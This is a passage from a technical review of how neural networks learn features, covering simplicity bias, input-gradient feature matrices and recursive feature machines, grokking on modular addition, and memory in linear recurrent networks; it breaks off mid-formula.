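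Clues in real data seldom predict the label perfectly. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of networks on several image and text tasks, using held-out data in which the misleading clue no longer predicted the label. After this retraining, the hidden layers from standard training did about as well as those from methods designed to reduce reliance on such clues. In these tasks, the networks had learned the useful features, but their original last layers had not used them well.

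Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, got a small network to use the photographs even when the digits are a perfect clue. He trained a four-layer network on the joined images and computed the three strongest singular directions of each weight matrix. In the first layer, the top two detected digits and had little signal in the photograph half. He then trained a new network from scratch, preventing its weights from using the directions he had computed, and repeated this many times, blocking more directions after each round.

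In the early rounds, the network misclassified almost every test image when given a digit from the wrong class, and changing the photograph had no effect. In later rounds, changing the photograph caused errors on more than 60% of the images. Neither training with Muon nor blocking directions without regard to the matrix structure of the weights made the network use the photographs.

This doesn't show that the first network had learned about vehicles without using that knowledge. The later networks learned about them from scratch, after the procedure had removed most of the useful information in the digits, and their error on ordinary test images rose. Yunis also trained a simple classifier on the hidden activations to tell cars from trucks. Its accuracy was 65.1% with networks from early rounds and 69.3% with networks from late rounds, but the second figure has an uncertainty of 3.9 points,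 and the classifier was large enough to have learned part of the task itself. In larger image networks, blocking directions gave no clear improvement over training several networks from different starting weights.

The directions with the most variance can also mislead us about what a network has learned. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a network trained to report two features of its input separately, one simple and one highly nonlinear. It learned both perfectly, but in the last hidden layer the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for only about 5%. A plot of the leading directions showed clear clusters for the simple feature and almost no trace of the complex one.

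Lampinen and colleagues identify two main causes. Networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variance. When the network learned the complex feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. There are also several ways to compute a nonlinear feature, and a network can spread its variance over several of them. We therefore can't infer much from the first network's digit detectors about whether it had also learned something about vehicles. The retraining experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues is better evidence that it had not.

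### More data changes the preferred clue

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which clue a network will use from the amount of training data. They treat learning as a way to store the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a model is

bits to describe the model + N × average bits per label,

where N is the number of examples. A more accurate model needs fewer bits per label, because it leaves less to correct.

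Suppose colour predicts the label 75% of the time and the shape of a digit always predicts it. Encoding each label takes about 0.81 bits with the colour model and none with the shape model. If the shape model itself takes 2,000 more bits to describe, the model and labels together take fewer bits with shape than with colour after about 2,500 examples. If colour is right 90% of the time, this happens only after about 4,300. In the dataset of Shah and colleagues, both halves of the image predict the label perfectly. The simpler digit model therefore takes fewer bits in total for any amount of data, and the account predicts that the network will never switch to the other half.

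More data can also make a network switch from a reliable feature to an unreliable one. To test this, Marty and colleagues used images from two sources, with the link between colour and label in one source the reverse of that in the other. Colour alone was therefore useless, but a watermark in the last column of pixels identified the source, and colour and watermark together determined the label exactly. To use the watermark, a network had to memorise 100 patterns. The digit's shape predicted the label correctly 85% of the time. The account predicts that networks will use the shape at first and the watermark once there is enough data. A network that uses the watermark would fail on images from a new source.

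To estimate how many bits it takes to describe a model, the researchers trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative. They then added up the extra loss on new examples before the network had fully learned the feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

They then trained small networks with two hidden layers on data that contained all the features, and shuffled one feature at a time across the test images to measure how much the network's accuracy depended on it. Across many settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The observed switches were gradual, whereas the theory predicts sudden ones.

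The prediction relies on measurements of how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature. It doesn't explain why colour takes fewer examples to learn than shape. The correlation rule and starvation help account for this. The theory also assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features, but real clues often overlap.

### Low frequencies in pictures of texture

Şirin and colleagues found a similar preference in photographs of tissue samples, textiles and ground surfaces, where the classes differ mainly in fine texture. Gradual changes in brightness across such an image often come from shading or the camera. This preference concerns frequencies in the input, so it differs from spectral bias.

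Researchers split each image into frequency components, removed the lowest ones from the training and test images, and trained new networks. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose by up to 10%. On images with artificial fog, which mostly changes low frequencies, it rose by up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, where object shapes matter more, it rose by only 0.6%. The original networks had therefore relied on low frequencies even though the higher ones predicted the classes better.

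Simplicity may not be the only reason. Low frequencies usually make up most of the variation in an image, so by the correlation rule a network should learn them early even if they are no simpler than the rest. Şirin and colleagues also rescaled the images after removing components, which enlarged the remaining fine detail. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing an easy clue from the effect of enlarging the others.

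Pretraining on large image collections reduced the problem but did not always remove it. DINOv2 still gained up to 1.5% on ground surfaces when the lowest frequencies were missing. A version of DINOv3 with about ten times as many parameters did not gain.

### When the preference helps

Many researchers see simplicity bias as one reason large networks generalise well, even though they have enough weights to memorise their training data. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that gradient starvation contributes to this. If new examples come from the same source as the training data, the strongest features will usually predict their labels too, and a network that ignores weaker features is less likely to learn accidental patterns. In the watermark experiment, the same preference made networks rely on the shape of the digit until there was enough data to make memorising the watermarks worthwhile.

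The preference does harm when the simple feature, often a background such as the water behind water birds, stops predicting the label after training. This happens only if the misleading feature is easier to learn than the intended one. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes an experiment with joined images in which one half was the intended clue and the other half was a perfect but unintended one. The networks got over 98% right without the unintended half when it was harder to learn, but only about 50%, which is chance, when it was easier.

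Relying on a simple feature can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data if a more complex one predicts the label better, as in the noisy artificial dataset and the texture photographs. According to the compression account, more training data should eventually correct this, but it can't help when the simple feature predicts every training label correctly.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate that case with a book of chess games in which a red arrow marks every best move. A network can get every move in the book right by following the arrows, which leaves almost no error signal from which to learn chess. In their view, the problem is that the network doesn't also learn chess, and learning the arrows does no harm in itself. The book contains enough information to learn chess, which the network will need in new games because they have no arrows.

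## Modular addition learned from input gradients alone

Shah and colleagues had to scramble half of every test image to find out which half a network used. The input gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, so it gives similar information for every pixel at once. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) propose in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* that input gradients also explain which features a network learns. A version of this work appeared in *Science* in 2024.

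### The average gradient outer product

For a single training example, let gᵢ be the derivative of the output with respect to input i, and form the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢ × gⱼ. The average of these matrices over all training examples is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. Each diagonal entry is the output's average squared sensitivity to one input.

Suppose the output is x₁ × x₂, a third input x₃ is irrelevant, and every input is +1 or −1 at random. The average product of the output with x₁ is the average of x₁²x₂, which is just the average of x₂, or 0. The same is true for the other two inputs, so by the correlation rule a linear unit would learn nothing. The derivatives of the output are (x₂, x₁, 0). Their squares are 1, 1 and 0, and the product x₁x₂ averages to 0, so the AGOP is

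diag(1, 1, 0),

a matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It picks out the two inputs that matter. However, these derivatives belong to a function that already computes the product. A linear unit with zero weights would give a matrix of zeros.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues' hypothesis, called the neural feature ansatz, is that training makes WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix, proportional to the AGOP or a power of it, with derivatives taken with respect to that layer's input. Each diagonal entry of WᵀW is the sum of the squared weights on one input. The proportionality isn't true by definition, because the AGOP also depends on all the later layers. If the first layer kept its random starting weights, the diagonal entries of WᵀW would be about equal, even if the output depended on only a few inputs.

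On 121 classification tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two matrices in networks with five hidden layers. They also trained a network on joined digits and photographs, and both matrices showed that it relied mainly on the digits. In a network that detected lipstick, the matrices unexpectedly highlighted the eyes. Giving every face the same lips lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, but replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%.

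These results show that the AGOP helps identify what a network relies on, but not that input gradients shaped the weights, since both matrices describe the same finished network. A harder test is to build a learner that can find features only through input gradients.

### Recursive feature machines

A kernel predictor compares a new input with every training example, multiplies each similarity by a coefficient, and adds up the results. It has no layers, and with a fixed measure of similarity it can't learn features. The recursive feature machine (RFM) of Radhakrishnan and colleagues changes the measure of similarity through a matrix M, which sets how much each input direction counts:

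1. Start with an M that counts all inputs equally.
2. Solve a set of linear equations for the coefficients that reproduce the training labels.
3. Compute the predictor's AGOP over the training examples.
4. Replace M with a power of the AGOP, often its square root, and return to step 2.

The product example shows what the reweighting does. Let M be diagonal, with entries m₁, m₂ and m₃, and measure the similarity of x and x′ by (m₁x₁x′₁ + m₂x₂x′₂ + m₃x₃x′₃)². An input and its negative are equally similar to every input, so the eight possible inputs form four pairs. We train on three pairs and hold out (1, −1, −1) and its negative, for which the correct output is −1. To keep M diagonal, we use only the diagonal of the AGOP.

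| Round | m₃ as a fraction of m₁ and m₂ | Prediction for the held-out pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.28 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.13 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.07 | −0.88 |

The predictor fits its training data exactly in every round, but at first it predicts the wrong sign for the held-out pair. Its gradients are already much larger for x₁ and x₂ than for x₃, so the next round gives x₃ less weight, and the prediction improves.

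The method also works on ordinary data. On the 121 tasks, the RFM averaged 85.37% accuracy, compared with 83.76% for the same type of kernel without reweighting and 79.37% for neural networks.

### Why waves solve modular addition

If +1 stands for even and −1 for odd, the product x₁x₂ shows whether the sum of two numbers is even or odd, which is addition modulo 2. Addition modulo p gives the remainder of a + b after division by p, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In the usual learning task, each number has its own block of p inputs, with a 1 in the position of that number and 0 everywhere else. This coding doesn't represent the order of the numbers, such as the fact that 4 lies between 3 and 5. As in the product example, knowing only one of the two numbers gives no information about the answer.

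The network sees part of the addition table and has to fill in the rest. In 2022, Power and colleagues found that a network could fit its training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on the others for a long time, then quickly become almost perfect on those too. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

Waves are useful here because they repeat. On a clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. One can also go around the circle k times while counting from 0 to p, which gives each number a the angle 2πka/p. A candidate answer c then gets the score

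cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is 1 if c is correct. To compute this score, a network needs only products of waves in a and waves in b, since cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. A recurrent network can count in a related way, by rotating its state.

One frequency k is enough in principle, but the margin is small. For p = 61, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.995. Adding the scores for all 30 frequencies gives 30 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every wrong answer.

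### Delayed generalisation without layers

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained RFMs on half of the addition table modulo 61. Training error was zero from the first round, but for about eight rounds test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly changed. Test accuracy then rose quickly to 100%.

The matrix M had been changing all along. Its block linking the first number to the second gradually developed diagonal stripes, so that each entry came to depend only on the sum or only on the difference of the two numbers, modulo 61. Mathematicians call a block circulant if its entries depend only on the difference, but Mallinar and colleagues use the word for both cases. Multiplying a wave by a circulant matrix changes the wave's size and phase but not its frequency, so the block handles each frequency separately.

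With a random circulant block built into M, an ordinary kernel predictor learned modular addition without any reweighting and outperformed the RFM, which had to learn its block. The task therefore requires circulant structure but no particular frequencies.

Neural networks with one hidden layer developed the same stripes. Their WᵀW had a correlation of 0.955 with the square root of the AGOP for addition, and at least 0.92 for subtraction, multiplication and division. For multiplication and division, the stripes appeared only after the researchers reordered the numbers. Transforming the inputs with a random circulant matrix also helped the networks. With 17.5% of the table as training data, they reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks with ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

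The RFM generalises late without hidden layers, small gradient steps or weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero), so none of these is necessary for delayed generalisation. The RFM also does not pass from a lazy to a rich regime, which some researchers have proposed as the cause of grokking in networks. But delayed generalisation can have more than one cause, and weight decay may still matter in networks.

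The theory covers less than the experiments. Mallinar and colleagues prove that kernel predictors with certain circulant matrices solve modular addition and subtraction by the wave method. Their proof uses the complete table and a separate, hand-built matrix for each possible answer, so it doesn't show that the RFM will find such matrices from half the table.

A recursive feature machine (RFM) sometimes fails to find the features needed for modular addition. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained an RFM on every pair modulo 61 except those that add a number to itself. It got all the missing pairs wrong. When they also removed one random pair from the training data, its test accuracy rose to 98%.

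The full training set contained (b, a) for every pair (a, b). Removing one pair broke this symmetry, while removing a pair together with its mirror image did not help. The 98% is for the Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off with distance. With the quadratic kernel, the researchers had to remove 200 random pairs to reach 91%. So the AGOP can also pick up accidental symmetries of the training set, which in this case kept the RFM from learning the rule.

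### Where weights and input gradients disagree

In linear networks, the hypothesis follows from the training equations. In the two-layer network of Saxe and colleagues, a mode's strengths a and b in the two layers stay equal if they start equal. The mode then contributes a² to WᵀW and (ab)² = a⁴ to the AGOP, so WᵀW is the square root of the AGOP. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) extends this to L layers, where the exponent is 1/L instead of 1/2. If the layers don't start with equal strengths, weight decay gradually balances them.

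Their counterexample for nonlinear networks has two ReLU units. One outputs the positive part of x₁ and the other the positive part of x₂, and the network adds them. The weight matrix is the identity, and so is WᵀW. The derivative for each input is 1 when that input is positive and 0 otherwise. If each input is positive half the time, independently of the other, the AGOP is

¼ × [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

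The off-diagonal entries are nonzero because both inputs are positive in a quarter of the examples. No positive power of this matrix is proportional to the identity, even though the network computes its target perfectly.

The AGOP can also exaggerate how much an input matters. Suppose the target is 0.1 × cos(100x₁) + x₂, with x₁ spread evenly between −π and π. The cosine term is small but steep, so the AGOP's diagonal entries are about 50 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. A predictor that ignored x₁ and output x₂ would be off by at most 0.1, but its AGOP entry for x₁ would be 0. A bias toward low-frequency functions could therefore produce a good predictor whose AGOP is far from the target's.

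### The features at convergence theorem

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, start from the point where training stops. With weight decay of strength λ, each step also subtracts a small multiple of the weights. When the weights no longer change, this pull must exactly cancel the update from the correlation rule:

λW = −average of (δ × hᵀ),

where h is the layer's input and δ contains its units' error signals. Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ and dividing by λ gives the theorem:

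WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of ((derivative of the loss with respect to h) × hᵀ).

The AGOP contains only derivatives of the output, whereas this formula contains the inputs themselves and derivatives of the loss. It applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and it has no power that must be tuned to the depth. It requires weight decay and a point where the loss has zero gradient with respect to W. These conditions do not imply that the network generalises well.

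In ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the formula generally matched the final weights better than the AGOP did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also built a task on which the two would differ. The target was 0.02 × x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and nearly all examples were the single input (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, the output is slightly sensitive to x₁ and x₂ and not at all to x₃ and x₄, so the AGOP highlights x₁ and x₂. The rare other examples still make the network learn x₃x₄, which needs much larger weights than 0.02 × x₁x₂ does. After training, the cosine similarity with WᵀW (1 for a perfect match) was 0.994 for the formula and below 0.068 for the AGOP.

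On CIFAR-10, the correlation was low for most of training and then rose sharply. The theorem therefore gives a condition that finished features must satisfy but doesn't explain how they develop. Beaglehole (2024), in *Feature Learning as Alignment*, instead attributes the match between weights and input gradients to an alignment that develops during gradient descent, and proves that this alignment occurs in specific high-dimensional settings.

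Boix-Adsera and colleagues also ran an RFM with their matrix in place of the AGOP. This version also learned addition modulo 61 after a delay and developed circulant blocks, though the two methods learned different matrices. For kernels like the quadratic one, they show that the two matrices have the same form and differ only in how they weight pairs of training examples. In the modular task, the two sets of weights were nearly proportional. The original RFM's success shows that input gradients are sufficient to find the features, but not that neural networks find them through the AGOP.

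### How a unit settles on one frequency

Neither matrix explains why a hidden unit in a neural network often ends up with a single frequency. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden ReLU units on the complete addition table modulo 23. After training, each unit's input weights followed one cosine wave and its output weights followed another of the same frequency, but together the units covered all 11 frequencies.

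To explain this, He and colleagues analyse units that square their summed input and start with very small random weights, which contain a little of every frequency. At first, the frequencies in a unit grow independently. Each one's growth rate depends on its size in the input and output weights and on how close its output phase is to twice its input phase. Training gradually brings the phases into this relation.

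Once the phases match, a frequency's strength v grows roughly in proportion to v², as in the linear attention heads. In suitable units of time, this gives

v = v₀/(1 − v₀t),

which shoots up as t approaches 1/v₀. If one frequency starts 10% stronger than another, the weaker one has grown only elevenfold by the time the stronger one shoots up. A small random advantage is therefore enough to decide which frequency dominates the unit.

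A single unit gives a poor answer, because squaring the two waves also produces unwanted waves. With many units whose phases are evenly spread, most of the unwanted waves cancel. The total score is highest for the correct sum a + b, with peaks about half as high at 2a and 2b.

He et al. use the same competition to explain grokking in networks. They trained a network on three-quarters of the table with strong weight decay. At first, the network fitted the training pairs with a mixture of frequencies in each unit. It also got these pairs right when they were reversed, but failed on pairs it had not seen in either order. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies, and the test loss fell sharply. Repeated reweighting seems to play a similar role in the RFM, since it also improves the features after the training error has reached zero.

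Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, gives a case in which a network with a single hidden unit keeps more than one frequency after training. For wide networks, however, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each unit keeps one frequency even in a generalised version of modular addition, and that the units are spread almost evenly over the possible frequencies.

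Other networks rely on fewer frequencies, and the learning rule affects how many. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) removes frequencies from trained networks to measure how much their accuracy depends on each. For addition modulo 31, networks trained with two different learning rules relied on a few leading frequencies, but those trained with one rule spread their reliance over more frequencies.

The order of the training examples can also influence which frequencies a network learns. In *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a network learned addition modulo 9,973 from examples sorted with a stride of 99. That ordering has a main frequency of 101, since 9,973/99 is about 101. After training, the network's 14 strongest frequencies were all multiples of 101, as predicted. With a fixed random order, a different frequency dominated early in training, and another later overtook it.

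All of this assumes that waves are the right way to describe the weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that gradient descent won't necessarily find waves just because they can solve the task, and tries to derive them from the training data instead. Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves the sum unchanged. If the training data contain the whole addition table, shifting all the numbers in this way leaves the data unchanged, so the average products in the first weight updates form circulant matrices. These matrices don't mix frequencies, so each frequency can at first grow on its own.

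## A recurrent network that decides how much of the past to keep

A recurrent network receives its inputs one at a time, unlike the network in modular addition, which receives both numbers at once. It can combine inputs only if its state retains information about the earlier ones, so training must also determine how much of the past the network keeps. In a linear recurrent network, one weight per unit can control this.

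### The gradient on the recurrent weight

Take again the recurrent unit whose state h is a single number, starting at zero. With a weight a on its input, it follows

new h = b × old h + a × x,

and after the last input the network outputs c × h. The last input reaches the output with strength c × a, the one before it with strength c × b × a, and an input k steps back with strength

c × bᵏ × a.

With b = 0, the network ignores the past.

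With squared loss, the update to b is the average product of the residual (target minus output) and the derivative of the output with respect to b. That derivative is a weighted sum of past inputs, so under gradient flow

τ × db/dt = sum over k of k × c × bᵏ⁻¹ × a × (s_k − p_k).

Here s_k is the average product of the target with the input k steps back, and p_k is the average product of the network's output with the same input. The task requires the value s_k, and the network currently produces p_k. While a, b and c are positive, an input with s_k above p_k pushes b up, and one with s_k below p_k pushes it down.

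The supply depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Let every input have variance 1, and let C(m) be the average product of two inputs m steps apart. Then

p_k = c × a × sum over j of bʲ × C(j − k).

If successive inputs are uncorrelated, only the term j = k remains, so the supply is c × bᵏ × a. If they are correlated, the network's response to one input also supplies some correlation with neighbouring inputs.

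A larger linear network splits into independent units of this kind under conditions much like those for the deep linear network. Its weights must start aligned with the modes of the task, and the modes must keep the same directions at every time step, though their strengths can vary.

### Uncorrelated inputs

In *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025) solved the case of inputs that are uncorrelated over time. If the demand shrinks by the same factor λ with each step into the past, so that s_k = δ × λᵏ, the network can meet every demand exactly, with b = λ and c × a = δ.

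The deep linear network learned stronger modes first. In the recurrent network, the timing of the demand matters too, because b usually starts below 1 and the gradient from old inputs vanishes. Proca and colleagues found that the network learns a mode faster if the mode's demands are larger or concern more recent inputs.

In most tasks, the weights that the output should give to past inputs don't shrink by a constant factor with each step back, so the network can only approximate them. When the inputs are uncorrelated, their contributions to the variance of the output add up to (c × a)² × (1 + b² + b⁴ + …). This variance is a term in the loss, and keeping more of the past increases that term even when the task makes some use of it.

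Suppose that only two inputs matter, the current one with demand κ and the oldest one, T − 1 steps back, with demand β. As b rises slightly above zero, the old input's contribution grows in proportion to bᵀ⁻¹, while the penalty grows in proportion to b². In sequences of more than three steps, the penalty for a small b therefore outweighs the benefit, however large β is, and only a much larger b can give a net benefit. In simulations, the trained b stayed near zero while β was small compared with κ, then jumped. Proca and colleagues show analytically that the switch is abrupt for T > 3.

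### Learning to integrate noise

These equations assume alignment, but it can also develop during training. Bordelon and colleagues track a network of many linear units as it trains from small random weights. Its input is white noise, which is uncorrelated over time, and its target is a running total of that noise in which old values fade at a rate r. One vector of weights feeds the noise into the network, and another produces the output.

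Time is continuous in this model, and the eigenvalues of the recurrent weight matrix take the place of b. A pattern of activity with eigenvalue μ fades at the rate 1 − μ, so the network needs an eigenvalue of 1 − r to match the target's rate r, or 0.8 when r = 0.2. Small random weights give eigenvalues that fill a small disc around zero, called the bulk, so at first every pattern fades at a rate close to 1.

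While the weights are small, the gradient for the read-in vector is proportional to the read-out vector, and the gradient for the read-out vector is proportional to the read-in vector. Their sum therefore grows exponentially while their difference shrinks, and the two vectors align with the average of their starting directions. The recurrent matrix grows along the same direction, until one eigenvalue leaves the bulk. If σ is the radius of the bulk, this happens at about

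(1 + r)/2 × ln(1 + 4(1 + r)/σ).

With r = 0.2, the escape takes about 1.9 units of training time for σ = 0.2 and 3.3 units for σ = 0.02.

After that, three numbers describe the training: the sizes of the two vectors and the position of the escaped eigenvalue. The loss stays almost flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, more sharply than in the deep linear network. Bordelon and colleagues explain the sharpness with a simplified case, in which the read-in and read-out weights are already at their final size and the target never fades. The fading rate q of the network's slow pattern then follows

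q³ = q₀³ − 4.5t.

Starting from q₀ = 1, the network reaches perfect memory at t = 0.22. After 90% of that time, q has fallen only to 0.46, so memory is about twice as long as at the start. Almost all of the lengthening happens in the last tenth of the time. q falls at a rate proportional to 1/q², because a pattern that fades slowly accumulates more inputs and so receives a larger gradient.

A very wide network in the lazy regime can fit the target without this process only if the eigenvalue it needs already lies inside the bulk, which requires r to be between 1 − σ and 1 + σ.

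### A target that oscillates

Bordelon and colleagues also trained networks on a filter that oscillates as it fades, e^(−rt) × cos(ωt). A single real eigenvalue cannot produce this filter, so the network needs a pair of complex conjugate eigenvalues, 1 − r + iω and 1 − r − iω. Their real part sets how fast the filter fades, and their imaginary part sets its frequency. Two units that drive each other can have such a pair, as the potential and the adaptation current do in the adaptive spiking neuron.

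With r = 0.1, ω = 1 and very small starting weights, one eigenvalue left the bulk along the negative real axis, followed by a second. The two collided, left the axis as a conjugate pair, and moved to their targets. So gradient descent can create an oscillation in a network that starts with almost no internal dynamics. This is clearer evidence than the trained spiking networks provide, because nearly all of their neurons oscillated from the start.

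The theory does not yet predict the eigenvalues' escape from the bulk. With somewhat larger starting weights, the eigenvalues took quite different paths. When Bordelon and colleagues started a 250-unit network with a suitable pair of eigenvalues already outside the bulk, a two-unit network with eight weights closely reproduced the rest of its training. For a target with three different fading rates, the eigenvalues collided, separated and collided again before they settled, and there is no analysis of this behaviour.

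### When one input predicts the next

Unlike white noise, real sequences usually have correlated successive values. Today's temperature is close to yesterday's, so a network that responds only to today's temperature already has an output that correlates with yesterday's. In *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026) work out how much memory is worth learning when inputs are correlated in this way.

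Consider the unit at b = 0, where only the current input reaches the output. The best value of c × a is then s₀, the demand for the current input. The resulting output has an average product of s₀ × C(1) with the previous input, while the task demands s₁. Putting these values into the gradient for b leaves one term, which is positive if

s₁/s₀ > C(1).

Memory therefore grows only if the demand for the previous input, relative to the demand for the current one, exceeds the correlation between successive inputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated, any positive demand for the previous input is enough. The length of the sequence and the correlations over longer gaps affect how large b becomes once the relative demand passes this threshold, but they don't affect the threshold itself, because a tiny b brings in only the previous input.

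In the main simulations, the demand shrank by a factor of 0.6 per step and the sequences had 20 steps. The correlation between inputs also shrank by a constant factor per step. The table gives the value at which b settled and the resulting unit's output for two test inputs, one that stays at 1 and one that alternates between 1 and −1 and ends on 1.

| Correlation of successive inputs | Settled b | Output for constant input | Output for alternating input |
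|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.50 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The task requires the same thing in every row, but the unit learns a different feature. With uncorrelated inputs, it adds up recent inputs and responds four times as strongly to a constant input as to an alternating one. At a correlation of 0.9, its weights on the last three inputs are about 1.5, −0.8 and 0.4. It mostly subtracts the previous input from the current one, so it responds three times as strongly to the alternating input as to the constant one. Fokam and colleagues call this change detection.

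The unit doesn't go straight to these values. Early in training, c × a is tiny and the network supplies almost nothing, so the demand for past inputs raises b even when its final value is zero or negative. As c × a grows, the supply exceeds the demand, and training lowers b again, removing the memory.

### A second unit keeps the memory

The negative b arises partly because the network has only one unit. The best weights for this task combine a tail that shrinks by 0.6 per step with an extra weight on the current input. A single unit can't produce both, because its weight on the current input also sets the scale of its tail.

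Fokam and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units from small random weights, at five correlations between 0.7 and 0.9. In all 100 runs, one eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix settled at 0.6 and the other at 0. The second unit passed the current input to the output and kept no memory of earlier inputs. All five correlations are above the threshold at which a single-unit network loses its positive memory, but the two-unit networks kept a positive memory.

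The network still detects change by storing past inputs and subtracting them from the current one. At a correlation of 0.9, the best weights are about 2.4 on the current input, −0.7 on the previous one and −0.4 on the one before that. The lone unit approximates this with a negative b, which makes its weights alternate in sign, so the weight on the previous input has the right sign but the weight on the input before it has the wrong one. The lone unit achieves only about two-thirds of the possible reduction in loss, and a unit without memory achieves 57%.

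The threshold therefore determines whether a single unit adds up its inputs or compares them, but not whether a network with extra units will have any memory. Many modern sequence models are built with a direct path from the current input to the output, and these runs suggest that gradient descent can also create one when the inputs are correlated.

### Nineteen recorded series

Fokam and colleagues tested the threshold on realistic correlations using nineteen series from finance, weather, rivers, air pollution, brain recordings and sunspots. They took only the inputs from these series and made the targets with a linear filter, chosen so that the demand shrank by a factor λ per step. They then computed the value of λ at which the best b changed from negative to positive.

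In all nineteen series, this value was within 0.00015 of the correlation between the last two inputs. The correlations ranged from 0.14 for the volatility of an exchange rate to 0.98 for an electrode on the scalp. The formula evidently holds for irregular patterns of correlation too. But the targets were built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, and the best b came from the formula for the loss, not from training. The test therefore provides little evidence about how much memory a network would learn when forecasting the same series.

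In six other series, which were strongly periodic or changed very slowly, the best b jumped instead of passing smoothly through zero. For monthly carbon dioxide levels, the threshold predicted a change at λ = 0.70, but the best b jumped from −0.37 to 0.88 at λ = 0.55, where a second minimum of the loss, far from b = 0, had become the deeper one. Gradient flow that starts from b = 0 never reaches such a minimum, so in these series the b that training finds can differ from the best one.

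Daily returns of the S&P 500 and of Bitcoin have slightly negative correlations, so the threshold lies below zero. As predicted, the best b was positive even at λ = 0.01.

### Unaligned weights, noise and nonlinear units

The assumption of aligned starting weights seems to matter least. Fokam and colleagues got the same pair of eigenvalues from random starting weights whose scale varied fiftyfold. Proca and colleagues dropped both this assumption and that of uncorrelated inputs when they trained networks to output either the sum or the mean of four noisy inputs. Both tasks weight every input equally, so the theory predicts b = 1, and the networks learned that value. The networks trained on sums also worked on sequences of 100 inputs, but those trained on means did not, because they had learned to divide by four regardless of length.

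The assumption of fixed directions holds whenever the targets come from another linear recurrent network with suitably aligned weights. Proca and colleagues extended their equations to complex eigenvalues, which allow rotation. Fokam and colleagues also assume that all input directions have the same correlations over time. If the correlations differ between directions and aren't aligned with the modes, the modes can affect each other, and the equations for a single unit no longer apply.

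Noise inside the network has a larger effect. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) adds random fluctuations to the state in a model very similar to that of Bordelon and colleagues. The read-in and read-out weights then grow fastest along the least noisy direction, so their final values depend less on their starting values. The read-in weights also become larger than the read-out weights, because a strong input followed by a weak read-out gives the same response with less noise.

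If the sizes of these weights can't change, the network reduces the noise by forgetting faster. When the noise is as strong as the input, the best fading rate is 2.4 times the target's. As the noise variance approaches three times the input variance, the best rate goes to infinity and the memory disappears. If the weights can change but weight decay limits their size, strong noise instead drives the whole output to zero.

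For nonlinear networks, the evidence is more about the structure of the weight changes than about how much the network remembers. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) trained networks of 256 units with a smooth, saturating activation function on three neuroscience tasks. One task required the network to remember the sign of the latest pulse in each of two channels. After training, they kept only the strongest modes of the change in the recurrent weights. When the recurrent weights started at zero, two, four and six modes were enough for the three tasks. When they started at random values, fewer than about ten modes were enough.

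So nonlinear networks also learn these tasks by changing their weights in a few directions, as the linear theory suggests. The random starting weights also sped up learning, and when Schuessler and colleagues shuffled them after training, performance usually collapsed. Fokam and colleagues tested the memory threshold only in linear networks.

### A preference for short memory

The networks that learned to integrate noise built a long memory by moving an eigenvalue out of the bulk. Very wide networks with standard random weights stay in the lazy regime, where the eigenvalues hardly move. Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs*, prove that such a network trains exactly like a simple filter with a separate weight for each delay, except that the weights learn at different speeds. If the input and output weights start with variance 1, the speed for a delay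 of j steps is proportional to

j × vʲ⁻¹ + 2vʲ,

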